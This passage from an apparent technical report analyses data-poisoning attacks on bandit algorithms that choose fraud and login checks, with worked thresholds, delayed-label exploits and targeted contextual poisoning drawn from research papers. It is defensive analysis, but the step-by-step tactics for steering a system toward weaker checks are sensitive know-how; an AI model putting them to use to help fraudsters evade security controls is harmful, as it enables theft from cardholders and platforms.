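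1. The system prefers the light check and sends almost every new session to it.
2. Honest sessions pull the light check's average down from 0.84 towards its true value of 0.80.
3. Hardly anyone receives the strict check, so its average stays near 0.72.
4. Because 0.72 is lower than 0.80, the light check remains in front indefinitely.

A weaker attack would have only a temporary effect. With a hostile share of 10%, the strict check's recorded average is 0.81, so it leads again once the light check's falls from 0.82 back to 0.80. The effect lasts only if the hostile share exceeds the 11.1% found above, because the strict check's recorded average is then below the light check's true average.

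Wilson and colleagues report that Meta's system took only two days to drop a check that a bug had impaired.

### What brings the strict check back

Exploration can reverse the shift if the users it reaches are honest. Suppose the service in the example handles 1,000 sessions a day, all honest after the attacker leaves, and gives every past result equal weight. Under epsilon-greedy with 10% exploration, 50 sessions a day receive the strict check. These sessions average 0.90, and on the 17th day they raise the strict check's overall average above the light check's. With 1% exploration, only five sessions a day receive the strict check, and recovery takes about 160 days.

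On the same record, UCB, with the noise level of 0.3 used earlier, would try the strict check again after about seven weeks, and the good results would then keep it in use. Thompson sampling would practically never try it, because the strict check's false average of 0.72 lies more than eight standard deviations below 0.80 after 1,000 results. A system that discounts old data, as Meta's does, partly avoids this problem. As the poisoned records fade, the strict check's average becomes uncertain again, and the algorithm tries it more often.

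Companies tend to keep exploration low because it loses them sales. Adyen tested epsilon-greedy at rates of 1%, 4% and 6%. Vangara and Egg found that at the 1% setting, only 0.7% of payments received an option other than the one that looked best, because random draws sometimes picked that one too. They also found that a policy can make the data worse for training its successor even without an attacker. When SquareCB chose the options, the share of successful payments in the log rose from 87.4% to 93.5%. Models trained on that log performed 0.2% worse than models trained on the epsilon-greedy log, which Vangara and Egg attribute to the shortage of failed payments in the data.

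Exploration has also helped in choosing which card transactions experts examine. In *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams*, Soemers, Brys and colleagues (2018) tested their bandit on real data and in a simulation with fraudsters who adapt. The bandit earned more reward than commonly used models trained in advance, particularly when behaviour changed.

Exploration is much less useful while the attacker is still active. Hostile users receive their share of the exploratory strict checks and can keep failing them, which keeps the strict check's average low. The light check's average will fall, however, if the attacker starts stealing and the system immediately scores each theft as 0. With the strict check stuck at 0.72, theft in more than 10% of light-check sessions would eventually push the light check's average below that. The lower the strict check's average, the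 more the attacker can steal before the system switches back.

When adversaries learned to get past a warning screen on Instagram, the recorded harm led Meta's system to cut its use of the warning from 13% of the time to 4% within about a month. Known kinds of scraping soon appear in the logs, but payment fraud takes longer.

### When harm arrives late

Feedback delay is the time between an action and the system recording its harm. Until then, the system has to give the session a provisional score, which in fraud control is usually success. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the log behind Microsoft's online sales, where each purchase starts with its fraud flag set to "False". The flag changes only if a chargeback arrives, meaning the cardholder's bank has taken the money back. Microsoft treats a week's labels as final after 12 weeks.

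Suppose in the example that immediately after the poisoning the attacker turns to theft, which makes up 15% of the 1,000 daily sessions. Almost all sessions receive the light check, and the system does not explore. If the system recorded thefts at once, new light-check sessions would average $0.85\times 0.80=0.68$, and the light check's overall average would fall below 0.72 on the fourth day, after about 600 thefts. If thefts take 30 days to be reported and count as successes until then, new sessions appear to average 0.83, which is higher than the 0.80 average for honest users alone. Reports start to arrive on day 31, but each day also brings new thefts that still count as successes, so the overall average does not fall below 0.72 until day 116, after about 17,400 thefts.

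A system that trains only on recent data may never learn that the light check lets thefts through. If it uses only the last 30 days, each record leaves the training data before its fraud report arrives, so no theft counts against the light check. A short training window helps an operator get rid of poisoned records, but it also discards evidence of harm that is reported late.

Measured delays in detecting fraud differ according to whether investigators or cardholders catch it. Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied a system in which investigators block cards after an alert. The system blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and took a week to ten days to block the large majority. Cardholders reported some of the frauds that had raised no suspicion, sometimes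 weeks later.

Delays are longer when the label depends on bank reports and chargebacks. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from Ant International for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the fraud on record by late October, 65.5% had been reported within 30 days, 85.7% within 60, 93.9% within 90 and 98.3% within 120. These percentages leave out any fraud still unreported at that point. They fit an industry rule of thumb, reported in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), that payment companies often observe for 120 days or more before judging a fraud model.

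Partial reporting lowers the share of hostile sessions needed for poisoning, even if those sessions contain no fraud. Suppose the light check's entire shortfall of 0.20 in the example comes from ordinary fraud, and the strict check's entire shortfall of 0.10 comes from honest customers who give up. The system records abandoned sessions immediately, but records fraud only when somebody reports it. If 65.5% of the fraud has been reported, the light check appears to average 0.87, and the strict check's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03. The hostile share needed to reverse the ranking then drops from 9.1% to 3.0%, or seven hostile sessions a day against 200 honest ones. If none of the fraud has been reported, the light check appears to average 1.00, and the system ranks it above the strict check without any attacker.

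People react similarly to incomplete reports. Li and colleagues observed that when reported fraud falls, banks and Microsoft's manual reviewers become less cautious and probably let more fraud through. A group of fraudsters that paused for a few weeks could therefore expect more of its fraud to succeed afterwards, even without a bandit.

Bandit theory's two standard ways of handling late rewards both fit fraud poorly. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) studies advertising, where a sale may follow an advertisement by days. A sale that has not yet happened counts as zero, so delay makes every option look worse than it is. In fraud control, a purchase counts as a success until fraud is reported, so delay most favours the options that let the most fraud through. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025) leaves a reward out of the estimate until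 it arrives. But no event confirms that a purchase was honest, so the operator has to pick a date after which a purchase with no fraud report counts as a success. An attacker who knows the date can wait for it to pass.

Waiting for complete labels also delays learning. Li and colleagues warn that a system which learns only from final data is out of date by the time it acts. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, measured this in a simulation for Thumbtack, a marketplace that uses a bandit to choose push notifications. They delayed the reward by 0, 7 and 14 days. The bandit learned nothing until the delay had passed, and with a 14-day delay it did not settle on a good policy within the 60 days simulated. A bandit that waited 120 days for nearly complete fraud reports would always be learning from attacks from four months earlier.

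### Outcomes that never arrive

Labels that are missing because of the system's own decisions are a worse problem than delayed labels. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates the two cases. If neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model's decision or on the true answer, an estimate from the available labels merely lags behind. If either does, the estimate is biased, and waiting for more labels will not correct it. Fraud labels fall into the second group because a blocked payment can never turn into a chargeback, and a thief who abandons a strict check leaves the same record as a customer who lost patience.

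*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that an operator cannot guarantee a rule's current risk from such records alone. For any rule that approves some payments automatically, there are two possible worlds with identical data up to today. In one, every recently approved payment that is still unlabeled is honest, and in the other every one is fraudulent. The rule approves the same payments in both worlds, yet its current error rate is zero in one and 100% in the other. Deng obtains a guarantee by assuming that risk changes no faster than a rate the operator sets in advance. That may be reasonable for ordinary fraud, but someone who behaves well for a month and then starts stealing is trying to make the assumption fail.

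An absence of fraud reports can therefore be weak evidence that an account is honest. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a check on 20 accounts flagged by a detection method. All 20 had since been deactivated, and their case notes pointed to payment fraud. Many of the bans had been recorded under later cases, so these accounts were missing from the list of known fraudsters when the method flagged them because labelling and enforcement were slow. A bandit trained on the list at that time would have counted them as well behaved.

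### What the reward counts

The thresholds so far apply when the reward counts both lost customers and fraud. The table below changes only what the reward counts. In all four cases, as in the example, 20% of honest sessions on the light check end in fraud and 10% of those on the strict check end with the customer giving up.

| Reward | Strict check, honest average | Light check, honest average | What the attacker does on the strict check | Hostile share that puts the light check first |
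|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 0.90 | 1.00 | Nothing needed | None |
| Completion and fraud | 0.90 | 0.80 | Gives up | 9.1% |
| Complaints (weight 10) and fraud | 0.90 | 0.80 | Complains | 1.0% |
| Confirmed fraud only | 1.00 | 0.80 | Passes, then commits fraud | 16.7% |

**Completion.** If the reward counts only completion, the bandit favors the light check from the start, because nobody gives up on it and theft doesn't lower the reward. Adyen's reward is of this type, but fraud still affects the choice because a separate filter first removes options with high past fraud rates. Vangara and Egg report that this filter and other rules leave 2 to 15 options for each payment.

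**Complaints.** Few customers complain, so complaints matter only if the operator weights them heavily. In the table, one honest user in a hundred complains about the strict check, and the operator counts each complaint as ten failures, assuming that nine others go unreported. An attacker who passes the check and then complains therefore scores $1-10=-9$, and three such sessions a day are enough to change the learned choice against 200 honest ones. In Meta's Instagram experiment, bug reports were so rare that thirty false ones for every 10,000 accounts would have more than doubled the two-week total. The effect on Meta's choices would depend on how much weight it gave bug reports.

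If the reward counts only confirmed fraud, an attacker can't influence it by pretending to fail a check, because giving up on a code harms nobody. To make the strict check look worse, the attacker must pass it and then commit reported fraud in more than 16.7% of sessions. That takes stolen cards or accounts and the means to pass the check. However, fraud reports arrive slowly, and until they do, the two checks look equally good. Operators also need the reward to include a measure of inconvenience, which attackers can again manipulate by pretending to be inconvenienced.

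Much depends on how the operator scores an abandoned check. If abandonment counts as a lost customer, hostile users can lower the check's score by abandoning it. If it counts as a blocked thief, abandonment raises the score, even when an honest customer gives up in frustration, so the system will learn to use frustrating checks more often. Most operators will choose a score in between, and that choice changes the attacker's threshold.

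Adding a single cost term to the reward can greatly reduce a policy's use of a check. When Meta's engineers added the price of text messages, spending on them fell by 80%, with no significant change in scraping. The system had found other checks that worked about as well for most accounts. Outsiders could not easily fake this particular cost.

Even without an attacker, a quick substitute for a slow outcome can mislead a bandit. Thumbtack wanted customers to make a purchase within 30 days, but its bandit learned from a same-day signal. Customers who gave the signal were more likely to buy. Yet Lee and colleagues found that, across the five messages, those that produced the signal most often tended to lead to the fewest purchases, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. They treat this as a warning sign because five messages are too few for a firm test. In a simulation with the same fault, a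 policy that maximised the substitute did 50% worse than choosing at random. A security team that rewards same-day completion because fraud reports are slow runs the same risk, and hostile users can make the substitute even more misleading.

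## How much influence an attacker needs

The thresholds above are shares of traffic and do not depend on how long the system runs. Researchers who study attacks on bandit algorithms usually study how the attacker's total effort grows with the number of sessions $T$. They count an attack as successful if the algorithm chooses the target action in all but a vanishing fraction of sessions and the total effort is also a vanishing fraction of $T$. Since 2018 they have proved that such attacks exist against epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. The effort often grows only with the logarithm of $T$, which is 11.5 at 100,000 sessions and 13.8 at a million. But these results depend on the attacker's capabilities, and the earliest ones assume capabilities that nobody has at a login page.

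### Changing rewards in transit

In 2018, Jun and colleagues asked how much influence an attacker needs if they can see each choice the bandit makes, intercept its reward and subtract any amount $\alpha_t$ from it. They define the attack cost as the total change to the rewards, $\sum_t|\alpha_t|$.

Such an attacker could raise the rewards of the target action or lower those of the other actions. Raising the target's rewards takes more influence, because a successful attack makes the algorithm choose the target in nearly every session, and the attacker would have to alter the reward each time. Lowering the others requires altering a reward only when the algorithm tries one of them. An algorithm with logarithmic regret tries each action that looks inferior only about $\log T$ times, so the attacker has to alter its reward only about $\log T$ times.

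In the earlier example, the strict check averages 0.90 and the light check 0.80. If the noise $\sigma$ is 0.3 and the attacker keeps the strict check's average below the light check's by at least 0.3 plus an allowance for chance, the theorem for UCB gives two bounds that hold together with a probability of at least 95%. UCB chooses the strict check at most 126 times in a million sessions, and the attacker changes the rewards by at most 123 points in total. In a simulation with ten million rounds, UCB chose the inferior action in all but two rounds under attack, and in only 156 rounds without it. Most of the total change to the rewards came near the beginning, because a few large early changes made the better action look bad for a long time.

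Some of those early changes would push a reward far below zero, which a log that scores sessions between 0 and 1 could not record. The total change an attacker needs also depends on how large each change may be. An attacker who knows $T$ in advance and may change each reward by any amount needs a total of only about $\sqrt{\log T}$ against UCB. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Rangi and colleagues prove that no attack with a total change of smaller order than $\log T$ can do lasting damage to UCB, and they build their defence, Secure-UCB, on related results.

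Jun and colleagues designed separate attacks for epsilon-greedy and UCB. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) presents an attack that does not require knowing the algorithm. The attacker uses the true rewards to estimate an upper limit on how far another action's average exceeds the target's, and subtracts that amount from the reward whenever the algorithm chooses the other action. This works with high probability against any algorithm with logarithmic regret, and the total change to the rewards is also on the order of $\log T$. In simulations against UCB, however, this attack changed the rewards by much more in total than the one Jun and colleagues had designed for UCB.

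Liu and Shroff also considered learners that update in batches, as Meta's does every day and Adyen's did every week. Here the attacker alters the rewards in a finished batch so that the learner's next choice is the target action. In 1,000 trials with five actions and batches of 1,000 rounds, the attack always succeeded, even though the target was the worst of the five. Measured by the root of the summed squares, the changes were less than 10% of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

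### Acting without seeing the choice

Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, gave the attacker less information. Their attacker must fix the rewards of all actions before the algorithm chooses one, and the cost is the number of rounds in which any reward was altered. The attack has three steps:

1. Set every reward to 0, so that all actions look equally bad and each collects plenty of false results.
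2. Set the target's reward to 1 and keep the others at 0, until the target's average has recovered.
3. Stop.

Their test happens to use the averages of the strict and the light check, 0.9 and 0.8, over 50,000 rounds. Against UCB, the first step took 34 rounds and the second 66. This version of UCB adds a bonus of $\sqrt{\log T/N}$ to the average of an action with $N$ results. After 34 rounds of zeros, each check has 17 results, so the strict check's score is $\sqrt{10.8/17}\approx 0.80$, which is no higher than the light check's true average. The next 66 rounds all go to the light check, and their results of 1 bring its average back to 66/83, or 0.80. Its bonus then puts it clearly ahead of the strict check, whose score stays the same because it receives no new results.

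By the same reasoning, if the target's true average is $\mu$, each action needs about $\log T/\mu^2$ results of zero before its bonus falls to $\mu$, so the total for $K$ actions is of order $K\log T/\mu^2$. The total for Thompson sampling is of the same order. Attacking epsilon-greedy took 300 altered rounds in the test.

The attack against UCB altered only 0.2% of the rounds, but these were the first 100, and the attacker controlled all of them. At a login page, the equivalent would be an attacker who supplies all the early traffic for a newly launched check or a rare type of session.

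### Adding valid records

An ordinary user cannot alter other people's results, so Zeng and colleagues' 2025 fake-data model lets the attacker only add valid records. It measures the size of an attack in two ways, by the number of fake records and by the total distance between their rewards and the true averages.

The attack relies on what Zeng and colleagues call suppression. The attacker adds enough bad results for an action that UCB stops trying it. Their suppression lemma states how long this lasts. In terms of the two checks, suppose that

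$$\hat\mu_{\text{strict}}\le\hat\mu_{\text{light}}-2\beta(N_{\text{light}})-3\sigma\delta_0,\qquad \beta(N)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, UCB does not choose the strict check again before round

$$\exp\!\left(N_{\text{strict}}\,\delta_0^2\right).$$

Here $\delta_0$ is a margin that the attacker picks, and $\beta(N)$ allows for random error in an average of $N$ results. The proof uses the fact that once UCB stops choosing the strict check, that check's average and count stay fixed, and only its bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_{\text{strict}}}$, grows. The bonus reaches $3\sigma\delta_0$ when $\log t=N_{\text{strict}}\,\delta_0^2$. The light check's average may drift, but it is unlikely to fall by more than $2\beta$, and the condition already allows for a fall of that size.

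With 200 results for the strict check and $\delta_0=0.2$, the exponent is $200\times 0.04=8$, and $e^8$ is about 2,981. The system does not select the strict check again until about round 2,981, counted from the start of the system, not from the attack. With 400 results, the exponent doubles to 16, which delays the next selection until about round 8.9 million.

The lemma assumes a large margin. If $\sigma$ is 0.3, the term $3\sigma\delta_0$ is 0.18. With 800 results for the light check and a 5% chance of failure, $2\beta$ adds another 0.13. The strict check's average must therefore be at least about 0.31 below the light check's, or 0.49 at most. Its average from honest users is 0.90, so at least 91 of its 200 results must be complete failures, which means about 45% of its sessions must be hostile. In the earlier example, a hostile share of 9.1% was enough to reverse the ranking, but there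 the hostile sessions also raised the light check's average. The extra failures guarantee that UCB does not try the strict check at all for a while.

To keep an action suppressed for all $T$ rounds, the attacker waits for $\log T/\delta_0^2$ genuine results and then adds the fake ones. For 100,000 rounds and the same margin, the attacker waits for 288 genuine results on the strict check, then adds about 240 fake failures. With $K$ actions, the number of fake records is of order $K\log T$. Zeng and colleagues extend the argument to Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy, because these also limit how often they try an action that keeps looking worse than the others.

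A burst of 240 failures might attract attention. A second version of the attack therefore adds a few records at a time and waits between batches, but never long enough for the learner to try the suppressed action again. Zeng and colleagues tested both versions against UCB using MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The tests ran for 100,000 rounds with ten films as the actions, and the slower version could add at most five fake ratings at once. After some early exploration, UCB chose the target film in nearly every round under either attack, and the slower version needed about the same total manipulation or less. The learner in these tests accepted all feedback without checking it.

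### Poisoning the starting logs

Suppression by valid records fails when the target action itself earns close to the lowest possible reward, because no valid record can then make the other actions look much worse. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) covers this case. The learner starts with a log of earlier results, and the attacker has a single opportunity to add valid records to it, before launch. Every result after launch is genuine. The size of the attack is the number of records added.

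In the ordinary case, the attacker again suppresses the other actions. Suppose that the target's average is $\rho$ above the lowest reward. Another action whose results are all at the lowest reward stays behind for $T$ sessions if its bonus never exceeds $\rho$, which requires

$$N\ge\frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{\rho^2}$$

results. The light check's average of 0.80 leaves plenty of room. If $\rho$ is 0.5, $\sigma$ is 0.3 and the log contains nothing else about the strict check, 45 recorded failures keep UCB from trying it for a million sessions. With $K$ actions the cost is of order $K\log T$, the same as for fake records added later.

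If $\rho$ is close to zero, this number becomes enormous, and it is cheaper to raise the target's average as well. But genuine results dilute the fake successes after launch. On a scale from 0 to 1, holding the average at $\rho$ over $T$ sessions takes about $T\rho$ fake successes, so the total cost is roughly

$$T\rho+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

The attacker can choose $\rho$. Increasing it by 1% raises the number of fake records needed to promote the target by 1% and lowers the number needed to suppress the others by 2%. The total is therefore lowest when promotion takes twice as many records as suppression, so two-thirds of them go to the target. This minimum is of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$. Zeng, Poon and colleagues prove that, in this case, no attack that makes UCB choose the target in every session after launch can use substantially fewer records, and that any attack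 that achieves this minimum must split its records in about the same way. With two checks, a million sessions and $\sigma=0.3$, the attacker needs about 42,000 records, of which 28,000 are successes for the target.

In their experiment, the target was a film that only 11 of 669 raters had liked, and its competitors were popular films. Under the new attack, UCB chose the unpopular film in every round after launch, in every repetition. A simpler attack did not promote the target and only set the other films' rewards to the minimum whenever UCB chose them. After a million rounds with ten films, UCB was still choosing other films almost half the time.

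In security, a light check earns close to the lowest reward when almost everyone who receives it goes on to commit abuse. Taking no action against the accounts that reach Meta's bandit may be a similar case, since 90% of the flags on them are correct. An attacker who wanted the system to leave such accounts alone would have to supply a great deal of good behaviour and also make the other responses look bad.

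Meta started its bandit with old logs, but the theorem does not apply directly. Logs from its typical rules contained nothing about CAPTCHAs or warnings, so nobody could have planted records about them, and the system had to explore them after launch. Facebook's password prompt gave attackers more opportunity because it started from three weeks of random choices between its two responses, and anyone who used it in those weeks could leave results for both.

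The low estimates of the influence an attacker needs also depend on a small honest log. In the film experiment, each film started with only five genuine ratings. If the starting log holds 100,000 honest sessions split between the strict and the light check, the attacker needs more than 10,000 hostile sessions just to reverse the ranking of the two checks. Zeng, Poon and colleagues point out that a larger honest log also shrinks the uncertainty bonuses, which helps the attacker keep an action suppressed, but they do not determine the combined effect.

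### Algorithms built for adversarial rewards

The forms of UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy described above assume that an action's average reward is a guide to its future rewards. Exp3 is the best known of the bandit algorithms that do not make this assumption. It chooses actions at random, with probabilities that fall as an action's past losses add up. Its regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than about $\sqrt T$ for any sequence of rewards, even one that an opponent has designed. Xu and colleagues note that Exp3 therefore withstands their attack.

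Ma and Zhou nevertheless found a way to steer the algorithm toward a target action. Whenever it chooses another action, their attacker raises the loss to the maximum. The target then looks like the best action, so the algorithm's regret guarantee ensures that it almost always chooses the target. If the regret grows like $T^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is at least 1/2, the total change to the losses is also of order $T^\alpha$, as long as the target's loss stays clearly below the maximum. If the target always has the maximum loss, the attacker must also reduce it slightly, and the total change rises to order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$. For Exp3 these orders are $T^{1/2}$ and $T^{3/4}$. Ma and Zhou also prove that an attack designed to work on every algorithm with regret $T^\alpha$ must change the losses by a total of at least order $T^\alpha$ against some of them.

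The two findings about Exp3 are compatible because the papers measure corruption differently. An attacker who cannot see Exp3's choice has to corrupt every round to mislead it consistently, and Xu and colleagues count all of those rounds. Ma and Zhou's attacker sees the choice, and they count corruption only in the rounds where Exp3 picks something other than the target, which become rare.

In their simulation with a million rounds, Exp3 chose the worse of two actions 1.5% of the time without an attack and 98.5% of the time with one. The attack changed the losses by a total of about 14,500, where each loss was at most 1. They also attacked ExpRb, a version of Exp3 designed to tolerate a fixed budget of corruption. It chose the attacker's target action in 98.3% of rounds when it assumed a small budget and in 63.2% when it assumed a very large one. Attacking ExpRb required larger total changes,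 up to 368,000.

### What carries over to a security system

Someone at a login page can give feedback only on the check they received, and honest users receive the same checks. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019) models a similar situation. Its adversary sees which action the learner chose and may replace the reward with any value, but the replaced rewards must never exceed a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of any action's results. This share corresponds to the hostile share $q$ in the earlier example.

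The limit applies from the first round, so it excludes the 100-round attack of Xu and colleagues. A real attacker isn't bound by this limit and might well supply most of the first hundred sessions of a rare type.

| Source | What the attacker can do | What counts as cost | Cost over $T$ sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues, Liu and Shroff | See each choice and change its reward | Total change | Order $\log T$ |
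| Xu and colleagues | Set all rewards before the choice | Altered rounds | Order $K\log T/\mu^2$ for UCB |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Add valid records for any action at any time | Records added, and their distance from the true averages | Order $K\log T$ for UCB |
| Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026 | Add valid records before launch | Records added | Order $K\log T$ for UCB, or $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ near the lowest reward |
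| Ma and Zhou | See each choice and change its loss within the valid range | Total change | Order $T^\alpha$ to $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$ |
| *What You See May Not Be What You Get* | Replace a fixed share of each action's rewards | Share of rewards | Up to $\varepsilon T$ rewards |

These results are all for bandits that don't use context, so they measure how much influence an attacker needs to change the bandit's choice for everyone. An attack on a contextual bandit may need to change the choice for only one kind of session.

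The 240 fake failures in the 100,000-round example are only 0.24% of all rounds, but the attacker has to deliver them while the strict check collects 288 honest results. If the system assigns checks without regard to who is behind a session, the attacker needs to supply about 45% of all traffic during that period. The attack is harder if the system already prefers the light check, because a session only produces a result for the check it receives. With 10% exploration split evenly between two checks, only one session in twenty receives the strict one, so 240 results take about 4,800 hostile sessions.

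The same limit affects an attacker who stays. If the system tries the strict check only $\log T$ times, the attacker must supply a certain share of those trials. Because the attacker cannot predict when they will happen, it must supply that share of all sessions. The total change to the rewards may then be logarithmic in $T$, while the number of sessions the attacker must supply grows in proportion to $T$.

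The total reward change needed to attack epsilon-greedy grows logarithmically only if the exploration rate shrinks over time. If the rate falls as $2/t$ with two checks, the strict check gets about 14 exploratory sessions in a million. If it stays at 10%, as with Facebook's password prompt, the strict check gets 50,000. An attacker of the kind Jun and colleagues describe must lower the rewards in those sessions by 0.10 on average to close the gap between the checks. That adds up to 5,000 points over a million sessions and 10,000 over two million.

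**Forgetting.** A system that discards old data makes the attacker start again. Suppose it learns only from the most recent $W$ sessions, and let $m$ be the smallest number of hostile sessions that a window of this length must contain for the light check to stay in front. A period of $T$ sessions contains $\lfloor T/W\rfloor$ windows that do not overlap, and each needs its own $m$ hostile sessions. The total is therefore at least

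$$m\left\lfloor\frac{T}{W}\right\rfloor,$$

which grows in proportion to time. In the earlier example, the attacker needs more than one hostile session for every ten honest ones. With 200 honest sessions a day and a 30-day window, $m$ is 601, and a year of influence takes at least 7,212 hostile sessions.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The window has a fixed length, and honest users keep arriving and behaving as before.
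- Hostile and honest sessions receive each check in the same proportions.
- The system explores enough for a window of honest results to put the strict check back in front.
- The attacker wants the light check in front all the time, not just for a few days.

The assumption about exploration matters most. If a system stops exploring, its window will eventually contain no results for the strict check. Its behavior then depends on its default, and it may keep using the light check even if the attacker does nothing more.

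Gradual forgetting, as in Meta's system, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose each new session multiplies the weight of all earlier records by $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1. The total weight settles at $1/(1-\gamma)$, and hostile records must make up a share $q$ of it. Each session reduces the hostile weight by $q$, so the attacker must on average contribute $q$ new hostile sessions each time to replace it. Over $T$ sessions, the attacker needs $qT$ hostile sessions, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Faster forgetting therefore does not increase the number of hostile sessions that a continuing attack needs, and it lets a new attacker reach the share $q$ sooner. An attacker who supplies 20% of the traffic would reverse the ranking in the example after about 14 days with a 30-day window, and after about 166 days with a one-year window.

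These thresholds also apply to algorithms built for adversarial rewards, such as Exp3. If hostile sessions arrive at random and make up more than 9.1% of the traffic, the light check has a higher average recorded reward, and Exp3 will learn to choose it more often, as its guarantee requires.

An attack that needs hostile sessions in proportion to time can still be profitable, because the proceeds of fraud also grow with time. The number of hostile sessions may not even rise with the amount stolen. Suppose that the thieves in the example abandon the strict check whenever they get it, and that the system scores both an abandoned check and a theft as 0. The thieves' attempts then lower the averages of both checks by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. Against 200 honest sessions a day, 21 well-placed hostile sessions keep the light check ranked first whether the thieves steal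 five times a day or fifty. Both averages would fall, however, and an operator who watched the overall scores as well as the ranking could notice.

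## Steering the decision for one group of users

A card thief needs a weaker check only for the payments they plan to make, and a system that uses context can misjudge those payments while treating all others correctly. Context also gives the attacker more options, because users choose much of it, such as the device, the time of day and the amount. Shared weights can then let the result of one session affect decisions in sessions with quite different contexts.

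### How one session changes the predictions for others

The ridge regression in Meta's system shows how this happens. When a new session with context $x$ and reward $r$ joins the training data for one check, that check's weights $\theta$ change by

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{r-x^\top\theta}{1+x^\top\Sigma x}\;\Sigma x.$$

The numerator is the gap between the reward and the prediction. The matrix $\Sigma$ is large in directions where the system has little data, so the same gap moves the weights further if the session is unusual. Up to a constant, $x^\top\Sigma x$ is also the variance that Meta's system uses for exploration, so the sessions the system is least certain about have the most influence on it.

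Suppose a shop has 1,000 honest payments on record for its strict check. The check's model has two features: a constant 1, and $z$, the number of standard deviations by which the payment exceeds the average. The average is €60 and the standard deviation €40, so a payment of €100 has $z=1$ and one of €460 has $z=10$. Honest payments earn an average reward of 0.90 on the strict check whatever the amount, so the weights are 0.90 and 0. The light check's predicted reward is 0.80 for every amount, and $\lambda$ is small enough to ignore. The attacker starts ten purchases and fails the strict check each time. The table gives the strict check's predicted reward.

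| Amount | Before the attack | After ten failures at €100 | After ten failures at €460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| €60 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| €100 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| €180 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| €260 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The failures at €460 give the amount a weight of −0.045, five times the effect of the failures at €100. The system now ranks the light check first for every payment above about €145. Honest customers who spend €180 get the light check although nobody failed a check at that price, and a thief using one of their cards gets it too. The ten failures make up only 1% of the strict check's records, whereas without context the attacker needed more than 11.1%. They also cost nothing, because the attacker abandons each purchase before paying.

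More extreme amounts are not always better for the attacker. Ten failures at €4,060 would give the amount a weight of only −0.009, because a line that reaches zero that far out needs little slope. Sharing weights can also help the operator. Another 1,000 honest strict checks on similarly varied payments would raise the threshold from €145 to roughly €190. The damage spreads this far only because the model fits one straight line to all amounts. Separate weights for each price band would confine it to the attacker's band, but the operator would need enough honest data in every band.

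### Altering the log for one kind of user

Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, calculated how much an attacker would have to alter the stored results to change the choice for one context. Their attacker breaks into a news site at night, after it has collected the day's clicks and before it retrains, and knows both the algorithm and all the data. Because the weights in ridge regression are a linear function of the recorded rewards, finding the smallest change that puts a target article first for a chosen kind of reader is a standard optimisation problem. The solution raises the target's rewards among readers who resemble the chosen kind, and can lower those of competing articles among the same readers.

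The test of the attack used a log of clicks from Yahoo's front page in May 2009, with 20 articles, 8,000 visits as training data and six features per reader. The target was always the article that the algorithm ranked last for the chosen reader. Flipping 82 records was enough to steer the decision for the most common type of reader, 9 for a moderately common type and 19 for the rarest. Every flip changed a non-click on the target article to a click.

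The attack also changed the article for readers whom the attacker had not chosen. This happened in 54% of test visits when the attack targeted the most common type, 7.5% for the middling type and 50% for the rarest. An operator might notice changes in half of visits. But when Ma and colleagues increased the number of features in simulations, the median share of affected contexts fell from 44% to 9% and then to 4%. This suggests that an attack on a model with 201 features, such as Meta's for Instagram, might change little for users outside its target group. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* also finds that models with more features are more vulnerable, because the attacker needs to make a smaller change. But its attacker alters the weights of the model that supplies the bandit's rewards, which requires access to the operator's files.

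Ma and colleagues also worked out when their attack must fail. This happens if the chosen context has nothing in common with any past context in which the system chose either the target or some rival action, and that rival has the larger uncertainty bonus. The recorded rewards then affect neither action's prediction, so no change to them can put the target first. A long honest history makes steering harder, but it also fills these gaps in the record, so the attacker can steer the decision for practically any group of users.

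Ordinary users cannot rewrite stored clicks, but a user could produce similar records by taking on the right features and clicking when the article appears. At a login page, a user could do the same with accounts that resemble the target group, receive the light check and behave well. This would take somewhat more sessions than the number of flips, because new records leave the genuine ones in place. The user would also have to choose the sessions without seeing the log.

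### Altering rewards, actions or contexts in transit

In other studies, the attacker sits between the users and the learner and can interfere in any session. In one attack from *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Rozière and colleagues), the attacker replaces the reward of every action outside a target set with random noise around zero. These actions then look worthless in every context, so any algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero settles on the target. In tests with a million rounds on film and joke ratings, four algorithms chose the target in more than 94% of rounds on average and in at least 77% in the worst case.

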